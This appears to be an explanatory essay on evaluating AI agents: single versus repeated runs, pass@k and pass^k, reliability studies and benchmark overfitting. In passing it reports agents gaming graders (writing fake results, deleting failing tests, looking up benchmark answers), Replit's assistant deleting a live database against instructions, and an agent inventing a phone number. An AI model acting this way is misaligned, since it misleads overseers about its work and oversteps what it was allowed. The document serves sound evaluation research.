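Devin went on general sale in December 2024, and the research lab Answer.AI tried it for a month. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), the lab's report, begins with two successes. Devin moved data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet, and it built a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. Of the other 18 tasks, 14 failed, 3 were inconclusive, and the team counted 1 as a success although some of the code was wrong. Devin spent more than a day on a deployment that the hosting service didn't support, inventing features that didn't exist. Tasks that resembled the early successes also failed, and the team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work.

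These 20 tasks are better evidence than the video, but still limited. TweakTown's figure of 85% counts the inconclusive results as failures. Even if the tasks had been a random sample of the lab's work, the exact 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 3% to 38%. All five attempts to modify existing projects failed, and most of them involved the lab's own programming tools, which Devin handled badly. A company with more conventional software might have done better, though an engineer at Liquid AI had a similar experience at about the same time. His *Testing Devin* (2024) reports one full and one partial success on ten tasks, at a cost of $212.

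Devin has improved since then. By April 2025, the same engineer, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), compared it to having three to five interns and had bought a subscription for his personal projects, although it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. In November 2025, Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reported that customers had merged 67% of Devin's pull requests (proposed code changes) into their software, up from 34% a year earlier. Cognition conceded that Devin still could not handle an ambiguous project from start to finish. Amplifying's *Devin* (2026), an outside count, found that developers had merged 70.4% of 83,590 public Devin pull requests from late August to mid-October 2026, up from 60.3% in the previous eight weeks.

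These percentages can't be compared directly with Answer.AI's 3 in 20, because users have learned which jobs to give Devin and a merged change isn't necessarily correct. But anyone who cites the January 2025 trial as evidence of what Devin can do now is relying on a test of a much older product.

### When one run is enough

One successful run is enough to show that something is possible. If an agent took an app through Apple's review, later failures don't change the fact that an agent can do it. The evidence still has to show that the run happened as described. Someone must have checked the outcome, and the claim must include any human help. If the claim is that the agent can find a solution, it must not have copied an existing one.

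One run is also enough when the output is itself the goal and other people can check it independently. Suppose a mathematician conjectures that the fifth powers of four positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power, and an agent replies with

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.$$

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, as anyone with a calculator can confirm. A long proof takes more work to check, but if someone writes it in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step.

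One counterexample refutes a conjecture, whether the agent found it on its first attempt or its ten-thousandth, and however much help it had. Nobody has to trust the agent either. Even with a long formal proof, people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Selecting only successes makes a vendor's recording useless as evidence about a success rate, but it doesn't make a counterexample or proof less valid. Selection would matter if someone used the result to predict how often the agent will solve other problems, because they would need to know which problems it had tried.

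Most software can't be checked so completely. Test suites cover only some of the programs that a compiler might receive, so Carlini's compiler could pass 99% of the tests in most suites and still fail on "hello world" as delivered. A buyer can inspect one finished program and decide to use it, but the decision depends on how thorough the inspection was.

A single harmful act refutes the claim that an agent never does such a thing. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite its instructions, which showed that instructions don't always prevent deletions. In a milder case, the CRUX agent invented a phone number. It had asked for help with its login details, so a reader might have expected it to ask for the number too. One such act can justify a new safeguard before anyone knows how often it happens, particularly if the harm would be hard to undo.

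### When one run is not enough

Reliability claims and rankings both need repeated runs. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) evaluated seven leading models on 36 long research and development tasks and found that performance varied substantially from run to run. If two agents each attempt such a task once, the difference in their results may be due to luck.

A single run also gives a poor estimate of typical cost. If Apple had approved the CRUX app in one day, or if the agent had checked less often, the run would have cost far less. A rejection could have raised the cost. The $25 spent on development may be closer to what another simple app would cost, but it also comes from only one run.

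A report can't support a claim of autonomy if it leaves out human help. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex tried to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both failed and produced solutions that exploited the scoring. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it, and the network could perform calculations absent from its training. Presenting this success as the agent's own work would have reversed the finding that both agents failed on their own.

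A reader also can't infer much from successes picked out of an unknown number of attempts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with AI-written papers that pass peer review. A developer can submit many papers cheaply, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. The problem is worse because acceptance depends partly on luck. The AI conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 avoided the problem by disclosing that they had submitted three manuscripts to a workshop and that one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

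### Single failures

Anecdotes of failure need the same scrutiny. A failed run shows that an agent can fail at a task, but it doesn't show that agents can't do the task, because that claim covers every attempt, harness and budget. If the CRUX researchers had stopped their run when the agent couldn't find its login details, they would have recorded a failure on a task that it completed after one prompt. People are also more likely to report failures, because a ridiculous mistake makes a better story than a routine success.

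In the second CRUX study, a careful attempt to learn from failures, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a major conference. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The researchers also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and found nearly all the same weaknesses, so a fault in one model or harness is unlikely to explain them.

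If we count the repeat as a third failure and treat the three runs as independent attempts at similar tasks, the results exclude only success rates above 63%. The trajectories are more informative. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, answered criticism by adding caveats, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. Similar behaviour in all the runs suggests a real weakness, but given the unspent budget, a different harness might have got more out of the models. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have affected their scores. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account of the work, calls the findings tentative, which is more accurate than its title.

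In the same runs, the agents repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, needing help with only one technical fault, a bug in the harness. This refuted what 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted before seeing any results, that the agents would get caught in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

Reports of failure also go out of date, unlike proofs of possibility. Carlini had given earlier models the same task. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a working compiler that couldn't handle any large real project, but its successor produced one that compiled Linux. A report of failure should therefore always include the model, the harness and the date.

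### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations. Each addresses a weakness that appears in the cases above.

1. *Specify the ability under test and what a success would imply.* This would have prevented much of the argument about the browser and the compiler, where some people were judging the agents' endurance and others the quality of the software.
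2. *Record when, why and how people intervened.* Readers can then judge the agent's autonomy for themselves. They may disagree with the decision to blame the CRUX crash on the equipment, for instance, but they know about it.
3. *Analyse the trajectories and publish them.* A bare success would have concealed the invented phone number. Publication doesn't make a run repeatable, but it lets outsiders check the analysis and ask new questions. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool for this purpose and applies it to one of the CRUX research runs, tracing how the work unfolded, where the agent spent its computing budget and how its subagents coordinated.
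4. *Monitor the run as it happens.* Reading a trajectory afterwards comes too late to stop a false entry on a form. In another project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A second agent could watch for such actions and alert a person.
5. *Do dry runs first.* Otherwise, a fault in the harness or the success criteria may look like a failure of the agent.
6. *Report the cost.* A success that took $20,000 has different implications from one that took $25, and readers need the budget to judge whether more money would have turned a failure into a success.

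None of the six explicitly covers the number of attempts, but elsewhere in the paper Kapoor and colleagues advise evaluators to report the success rate per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, alongside a best-case result where feasible. An evaluator who can do only one run can at least report that there was only one. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a success came on the first attempt or was the best of fifty.

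## Repeating a task, unchanged and slightly altered

Handling a refund, unlike building a compiler, is a small enough task for an agent to repeat many times. The shop can count how often the same request succeeds, then reword the request or make a tool fail and count again.

### Counting successes over repeated runs

Suppose the agent succeeds in $c$ out of $n$ runs of a task. For that task, the standard estimators of pass@1, pass@k (at least one success in $k$ attempts) and pass^k (success in all $k$) are

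$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. The estimate of pass@k is the share of these selections that contain at least one success, and the estimate of pass^k is the share that contain only successes. The evaluator needs at least $k$ runs of each task and averages each estimate over all tasks.

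The right measure depends on what happens to the failures. If a proof checker can pick out the one correct proof among ten attempts, pass@10 is the relevant figure. A shop issuing refunds has more use for pass^k, because each wrong refund affects a customer.

With 8 successes in 10 runs, an evaluator who wants pass^8 could raise the observed rate of 80% to the eighth power, which gives 16.8%. The formula gives 1/45, or 2.2%, because there are 45 ways to choose 8 runs out of 10 and only one of them leaves out both failures. To see why the answers differ so much, suppose the true success rate is exactly 80%, so that the true pass^8 is 16.8%. Ten runs can still turn out in several ways:

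| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Estimate from the formula | Observed rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The formula is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The other method overestimates, because a lucky result raises the eighth power much more than an unlucky one lowers it. The unbiased estimator is the better choice for a benchmark with many tasks, where errors on individual tasks largely cancel out. It is nearly useless for one task run ten times, since a single extra success can move it from 2.2% to 20%. The shop would need many more than ten runs to learn pass^8 for the bottle refund alone.

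An evaluator also can't calculate pass^k from pass@1. Suppose agents A and B both have a pass@1 of 80%. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so its pass^8 is $0.8^8$, or 17%. Agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest, so its pass^8 is $(1 + 0.6^8)/2$, or 51%. Pass@8 doesn't distinguish them either, because it is above 99.9% for both. In general, an agent with a pass@1 of 80% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 17%, if all tasks are equally hard for it, to 80%, if it solves each task either always or never.

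These figures describe repeats of the same task. If eight customers bring eight requests drawn at random, the chance that all eight succeed is 17% with either agent. Agent B is still easier to manage, because all its failures fall on half of the tasks, which the shop may be able to identify and give to staff. Pass^k matters more directly when the exact same job recurs, such as a monthly report.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be wide. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of the tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%. On about 42% of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so someone who watched a single run could have concluded either that the agent can do the task or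 that it can't.

### Fifteen models under repetition and disturbance

Rabanser and colleagues measured repeatability and resistance to small changes. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and $\tau$-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in $\tau$-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

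They then changed the conditions in three ways. First, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Second, they introduced faults, such as timeouts or server errors, into 20% of tool calls. Third, they changed the format of the data and tools, so that a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and a departure at 14:00:00 appeared as 2:00 PM.

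The measure of repeatability is outcome consistency:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left[\,1 - 4\,s_t\,(1 - s_t)\,\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $s_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Five failures score as high as five successes because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, since small samples are often lopsided. Anyone comparing results should use the version published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, in which Rabanser and colleagues thank readers for spotting a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation of an earlier preprint.

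Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. Across runs of the same task, agents tended to take the same kinds of action but in a different order, and on GAIA their token use and computing time varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. Some of the difference may also arise because the formula gives high scores to weak models that fail the same tasks every time.

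To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided accuracy under the changed conditions by ordinary accuracy and capped the result at 1. Most models scored close to 1 with injected faults and with changed formats, but the effect of paraphrases varied widely, particularly on GAIA. This is probably because an agent on $\tau$-bench has only a few possible actions, so it often takes the right one even if it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a slight misreading can start a completely different web search, and every later step builds on that search.

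The fault test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments followed this code, the agent saw only about one in ten of the faults, which means errors on roughly 2% of its calls. Each fault also replaced the call, so a failed refund had never gone through and was always safe to retry. A near-perfect score on this test therefore doesn't show that the agent can handle a refund that goes through and then times out.

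Rabanser and colleagues mainly conclude that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results. Over 24 months of model releases, the score rose moderately on $\tau$-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily on both. This slow trend is a less solid finding than the low consistency, because part of the gap comes from how the score is calculated. A model that used to fail a task in all five runs and now succeeds in three has improved, but its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04. Robustness to faults and format changes also had little room to rise, since most models were already near the maximum.

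The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and another harness could produce different results. Running at temperature zero probably makes agents look more consistent than they are at ordinary settings. The format changes leave out database migrations and new versions of a tool. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

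Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurements, in reply to a more basic objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They say this is true only at or near perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. When accuracy is lower, one agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its owner can learn to avoid, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time.

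When an agent repeats the same task, its pass^8 can't be lower than its pass@1 raised to the eighth power. An agent with a pass@1 of 99.4% therefore has a pass^8 of at least 95%, however its failures are spread. The objection is right for an agent this close to perfect, but a pass@1 of 80% guarantees a pass^8 of only 17%. Even perfect accuracy on the original wording doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on a paraphrase.

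### Comparing two conditions task by task

The robustness score is a ratio of two averages, so it can miss many changes in individual task results. If rewording the instructions breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others, accuracy stays the same and the score is a perfect 1.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same tasks under both conditions with two paired tests. For McNemar's test, they ran each task three times per condition and noted whether the agent succeeded every time. If $b$ is the number of tasks that became fully reliable under the new condition and $d$ is the number that stopped being so, the test statistic is

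$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-d)^2}{b+d}.$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. For example, 30 gains and 10 losses give a value of 10, which is hard to attribute to chance. With 110 gains and 90 losses, the net gain is also 20 tasks, but the value is only 2.

Unlike McNemar's test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes into account a task that goes from one success in three runs to two. The evaluator calculates the change in the number of successes for each task, drops the tasks with no change, ranks the rest by the size of the change and adds up the ranks of the improvements. If the total is much higher or lower than chance would produce, the condition probably made a difference.

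The table gives pass^3, the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs, under ordinary conditions and under two changes that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried.

| Model | Original task | Cosmetic changes to the screen | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

The cosmetic changes didn't affect how the computer worked, yet Claude lost 20 more tasks than it gained, a statistically significant loss. GPT-5's net loss of 10 tasks could be due to chance. Clearer instructions brought significant net gains of 48 tasks for GPT-5 and 22 for Claude. Kimi's net gain of 9 wasn't significant by McNemar's test, but the Wilcoxon test did detect an improvement, because Kimi succeeded more often on tasks that it still couldn't solve every time.

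The effect of clearer instructions suggests that some apparent unreliability comes from the task description. If a request has two reasonable interpretations and the grader accepts only one, an agent that chooses differently from run to run will look unreliable. But the researchers used the grading program to help rewrite the instructions, so the new versions also gave the agents a better idea of what the grader would check. Real customers have no such program, so the shop's agent would have to ask them what they mean.

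Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried to remove the randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and using software that prevents other requests on the server from affecting the output. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. None became fully repeatable, presumably because the computer still behaved slightly differently each time. Turning down the temperature therefore isn't enough to make an agent dependable, and it may even make a poor choice more frequent.

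### Pop-ups, frozen screens and new tools

*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnTrap, a benchmark that disturbs an agent while it operates a simulated Android phone. It has 236 tasks and ten kinds of disturbance. A window may pop up, the screen may freeze, or the phone may jump to an unrelated app. Other disturbances imitate the agent's own mistakes, for instance by moving its tap to the wrong place. Every task has to remain possible, and human reviewers found that 91% of the tasks they checked met this and two other criteria. The researchers revised the rest.

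Gan and colleagues tested 16 models and also asked people to do the tasks. The success rates for people and the three best-known commercial models were as follows:

| | Undisturbed | Pop-ups and alerts | Frozen screen | Average over disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
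| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 56.6% |

The disturbances hardly affected people, while the three models lost about 8 to 9 percentage points on average. On Rabanser and colleagues' robustness scale, the models would score between 0.87 and 0.90. The scores near 1 for injected faults therefore don't apply to every kind of disturbance, and anyone claiming that an agent "handles errors well" should specify which errors. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

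AnTrap reports success rates as pass@3, so an agent gets credit if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Single-attempt rates would probably be lower. Reasoning at length before acting didn't help much with the disturbances. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B started from a higher success rate than the ordinary version, but lost 6.1 points under disturbance, compared with 5.8 for the ordinary version.

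An agent's surroundings also change when its owner improves them. Suppose the shop adds functions for gift cards and loyalty points. The refund function is unchanged, but the agent now has to find it in a longer list. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents still solve old tasks after such additions. It took 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks and released the tools in stages, most frequently used first. After each stage, it retested the agent on the earlier tasks, whose content and required tools had stayed the same. It did the same with stored skills and with specialist agents to which a lead agent could delegate work.

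Ke and colleagues report in their summary that the largest relative losses on earlier tasks were 5.3% with added tools, 4.0% with added skills and 34.7% with added specialist agents. The paper's opening figure shows larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, perhaps because it shows individual cases rather than averages. The 34.7% loss may reflect a handful of tasks, because it comes from a set of 63 of which the agent solved only about one in twenty. In their other set of tasks, the researchers found a plausible mechanism. When an agent stopped solving a task, it had usually stopped calling on a specialist it needed. Distraction by the new specialists was less important.

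On a set of 454 office tasks, GPT-5 solved 26.0% when it received only the tools each task required. With the full catalogue, it solved 30.2% but used almost three times as many tokens. An owner who looked only at the average success rate would approve the change and might not notice that some established jobs had stopped working.

Rerunning old successes after every update would catch such losses, but the shop also has to rerun them with the old set of tools as a control. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, about one in five of the tasks it solved last month will fail on the next run even if nothing has changed. Only extra failures with the new tools count against the update.

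A test can also change the person the agent talks to. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated customers different personalities, from polite and easily distracted to confrontational. On one task, the pass rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. The experiment had only 19 conversations across five tasks, so the difference could easily be luck, but the method would suit the refund agent well.

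### Easy questions, sixteen answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repetition with variation. Its 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and collected six answers to every question. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The models answered in a single message and had no tools, so the results don't include the extra difficulties of an agent's work.

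The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, which required all 16 answers to be right. Small differences between models became large on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

How far a model's score fell depended on whether its errors were concentrated on a few questions or spread across many. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right 92.4% of the time because its errors fell on a few questions, much like those of agent B. If each of its answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, it would have got all 16 right only 70% of the time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six answers, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

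A success on the original question was also weak evidence about the variants. When one of the top 12 models got a question wrong, it usually answered the other three in that family correctly every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined. Its writer presumably thought the change was small. The right answer could differ between variants, so this test falls between rewording a task and setting a new one of the same kind.

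These percentages don't apply to easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original or a variant only if at least one model on a test panel got it wrong, and they required at least three of four people to solve the original. Even after that selection, people answered 90.8% of the originals correctly on a single try, less than the best models achieved on the full set. No person was asked the same question 16 times, so we don't know whether people would be more consistent than the models.

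### What repetition can't detect

All these tests measure how consistently an agent handles a given set of tasks and close variations of them, but not whether somebody tuned the agent to that set. Suppose a builder keeps adjusting the refund workflow until the bottle case works, and ends up writing into the instructions that water bottles are returnable and that the refund is $54.04. The workflow could then have a perfect pass^k on the bottle refund, succeeding in 59 out of 59 runs with every paraphrase and date format, and still tell the next customer the wrong amount.

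Builders can tune an agent to the disturbances as well. Gan and colleagues trained a separate copy of the phone agent GUI-Owl-7B for each kind of disturbance. Training with pop-ups raised its success rate when pop-ups appeared from 43.2% to 54.2%, whereas training without disturbances raised it only to 45.3%. But they tested each copy on the same kind of disturbance it had trained with, so the 11-point gain shows that an agent can learn to deal with pop-ups, not whether it would cope better with a kind of interruption it had not trained with. Some disturbances were also much harder to learn. For frozen screens, the same kind of training raised the success rate by only 2.5 points.

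High repeatability therefore can't replace a test on held-out tasks. But if a workflow succeeds only six times in ten on a task its builder has spent a week on, then even without that test the shop has little reason to expect better on requests nobody has prepared it for.

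## Benchmark overfitting: how it arises and how it is detected

A builder who tunes a workflow to one water bottle misleads only one shop. The same mistake is likely on a larger scale with public benchmarks, because anyone can read the tasks and companies advertise their scores. Benchmark overfitting arises in four ways, and a method that detects one may miss the others.

### Contamination

Contamination means that tasks or answers are in a model's training data or within an agent's reach during the test. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, is particularly exposed because its tasks are real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, and the programmers' fixes are public too. Developers train models on public code, so the training data may include the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose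 hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", although the task description doesn't explicitly ask for it. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and decided to implement it.

An agent with internet access can also look up a benchmark's answers. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They used a language model to search some of the trajectories for suspicious behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents had found the official answer online in eight cases, either in the published dataset or in a research paper.

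Eight cases are too few to distort many scores. A harness from the official $\tau$-bench repository had a bigger problem. It gave the model worked examples to imitate, some of which were actual test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results. They would not have found the leak from the scores alone.

### Repeated selection against one test set

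A score can also rise because the builder keeps edits that did well by luck. Suppose a shop tests its refund workflow on the same 50 conversations after every edit. One edit raises the score from 31 to 33, so the builder keeps it and tries another. Some of the edits kept this way improve the workflow in general, but others suit only these 50 conversations, or scored higher only because the runs happened to go well.

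Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*, because each new analysis depends on the results of earlier ones. In an extreme example, someone takes a test of 500 yes/no questions without reading them and hands in 100 answer sheets filled in by coin flips. Each sheet has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best of them will score about 56%. The person can do better by using all the scores. If they reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then take the majority answer to each question, the combined sheet will score about 64%, or about 79% if they start with 500 sheets.

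With $n$ questions and $k$ sheets, the expected gain over 50% is

$$\text{best single sheet: at most } \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}, \qquad \text{combined sheet: about } 0.32\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

where the second formula holds while $k$ is well below $n$. Choosing among many fixed candidates is fairly safe, because the logarithm grows slowly. Building each candidate from earlier scores can be much worse.

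Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout*. The shop would apply it as follows:

1. Divide the test conversations at random into a practice set, which the builder can inspect freely, and a holdout, which only a program can read.
2. When the builder submits a workflow, the program computes its score on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, say four points, the program reports the practice score. The builder learns almost nothing new about the holdout.
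4. If they differ by more, the program reports the holdout score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the builder can't work out the exact holdout score from which answer comes back.
5. When the budget is used up, the program stops answering, and the shop needs a new holdout.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Here the members are conversations, and no single one has much influence on the program's answers, so the builder can't adapt the workflow to individual conversations. The holdout has to grow with the number of answers that use up the budget, but only with the logarithm of the total number of submissions.

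The method is difficult to apply to agents. With only 50 conversations, the noise needed to protect them could hide a real improvement. The method also can't protect tasks that are already public. And a builder who reads the holdout trajectories learns much more than a score.

Selection also affects comparisons between companies. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) points out that a company may search at length for the best configuration of its new model and run it in the newest harness, while taking its rivals' scores from older or outside reports. The setup can matter a great deal, as when Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench in Anthropic's results and 50.3% in Meta's. Programs that automatically tune a harness do the same kind of selection much faster.

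### Training on imitations of the benchmark

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without training it on any of the test tasks. For example, if a benchmark contains 50 airline requests, the developer can generate 10,000 more that use the same database, rules and grader, and train the model on those. The model will probably improve at customer service. It may also learn that the simulated customers never lie about their bookings, or that the grader checks the database but not whether the agent asked for confirmation. Those lessons raise the score but are useless or harmful with real customers.

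Practitioners call this "benchmaxxing". *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from "benchleaking", where the test examples themselves enter the training data. In practice, benchmaxxing is hard to separate from ordinary training, because models also acquire abilities by training on similar tasks. It counts as overfitting only to the extent that the benchmark score rises more than performance on other tasks of the same kind.

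One possible symptom of benchmark overfitting is that a model behaves as if it were always taking a test. LatchBio ran the open model Kimi K3 on the company's own biology benchmarks and published the results in *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*. Kimi K3 had scored about as well as GPT-5.6 on coding benchmarks, but on LatchBio's tasks it was close to the older Claude Opus 4.6. In the 2,544 trajectories, it kept reasoning about what a "grader" would want, even when there was no grader. The lower biology scores don't prove overfitting, because a model can be better at coding than at biology. Its reasoning about graders suggests overfitting more strongly, but doesn't show which tasks the developer used in training.

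### Weak graders

If a grader accepts wrong solutions, an agent can succeed without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark that measures this behaviour, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that wrote plausible-looking results directly into their programs to satisfy the tests. A grader that wrongly accepts a constant share of solutions makes every score too high, but doesn't by itself make progress look faster. Overfitting begins when developers or agents get better at producing wrong solutions that pass.

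In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) measured how much these errors affect rankings. For the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, they used results from stricter tests that other researchers had written. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. At the median rate, an official score of 78% would fall to about 64%.

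The share of wrongly accepted solutions also differed between agents, typically by about two points, while neighbours on the leaderboard were usually only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the verdicts reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, but deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight. Dong and colleagues conclude that the order of neighbours is noise, so even a perfect grader wouldn't make it meaningful without more tasks or runs.

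Larger differences between agents were more likely to hold up. Under the official tests, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader. The stricter tests reduced this leading group to five. A buyer can therefore use the leaderboard to narrow the choice, but has no reason to prefer the first-ranked agent to the second.

### Five ways to detect overfitting

| Method | What the evaluator does | What it mainly detects | Main weakness |
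|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt test set | Collects new tasks by the original procedure | Contamination and repeated selection | The new tasks may be harder |
| Newer tasks | Uses tasks written after the model's training data ends | Contamination through training | Recent tasks may differ in kind, and soon become old |
| Mutated tasks | Changes a detail so that the old answer is wrong | Memorized answers and narrow training | The change may add difficulty |
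| Log inspection | Searches trajectories for lookups, recalled answers and tricks | Leaks during the run and exploited graders | The agent may not write down what it recalled |
| Grader audit | Rechecks verdicts with experts or stricter tests | Weak graders | It is expensive, and auditors also make mistakes |

A mutated version of the bottle refund task could change the price from $54.04 to $61.20. An agent that still promises $54.04 has probably memorized the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends collections such as LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench for newer tasks.

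### Two rebuilt test sets

Researchers worried about overfitting long before there were agents. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had been a central benchmark in image recognition for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt its test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and selected 10,000 new images. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark.

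Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. To find out why, Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts. In terms of accuracy $A$, with $S$ and $S'$ for the old and new test sets and $D$ and $D'$ for the populations behind them,

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

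Adaptivity is the score inflation that comes from choosing models by their results on the old test set. Sampling error could account for only about one point on 10,000 images. One model's result isn't enough to separate the other two parts, so the researchers compared many models from different years. If developers had been overfitting to the old test set, the scores of later models should have dropped more, because those models came after more rounds of selection.

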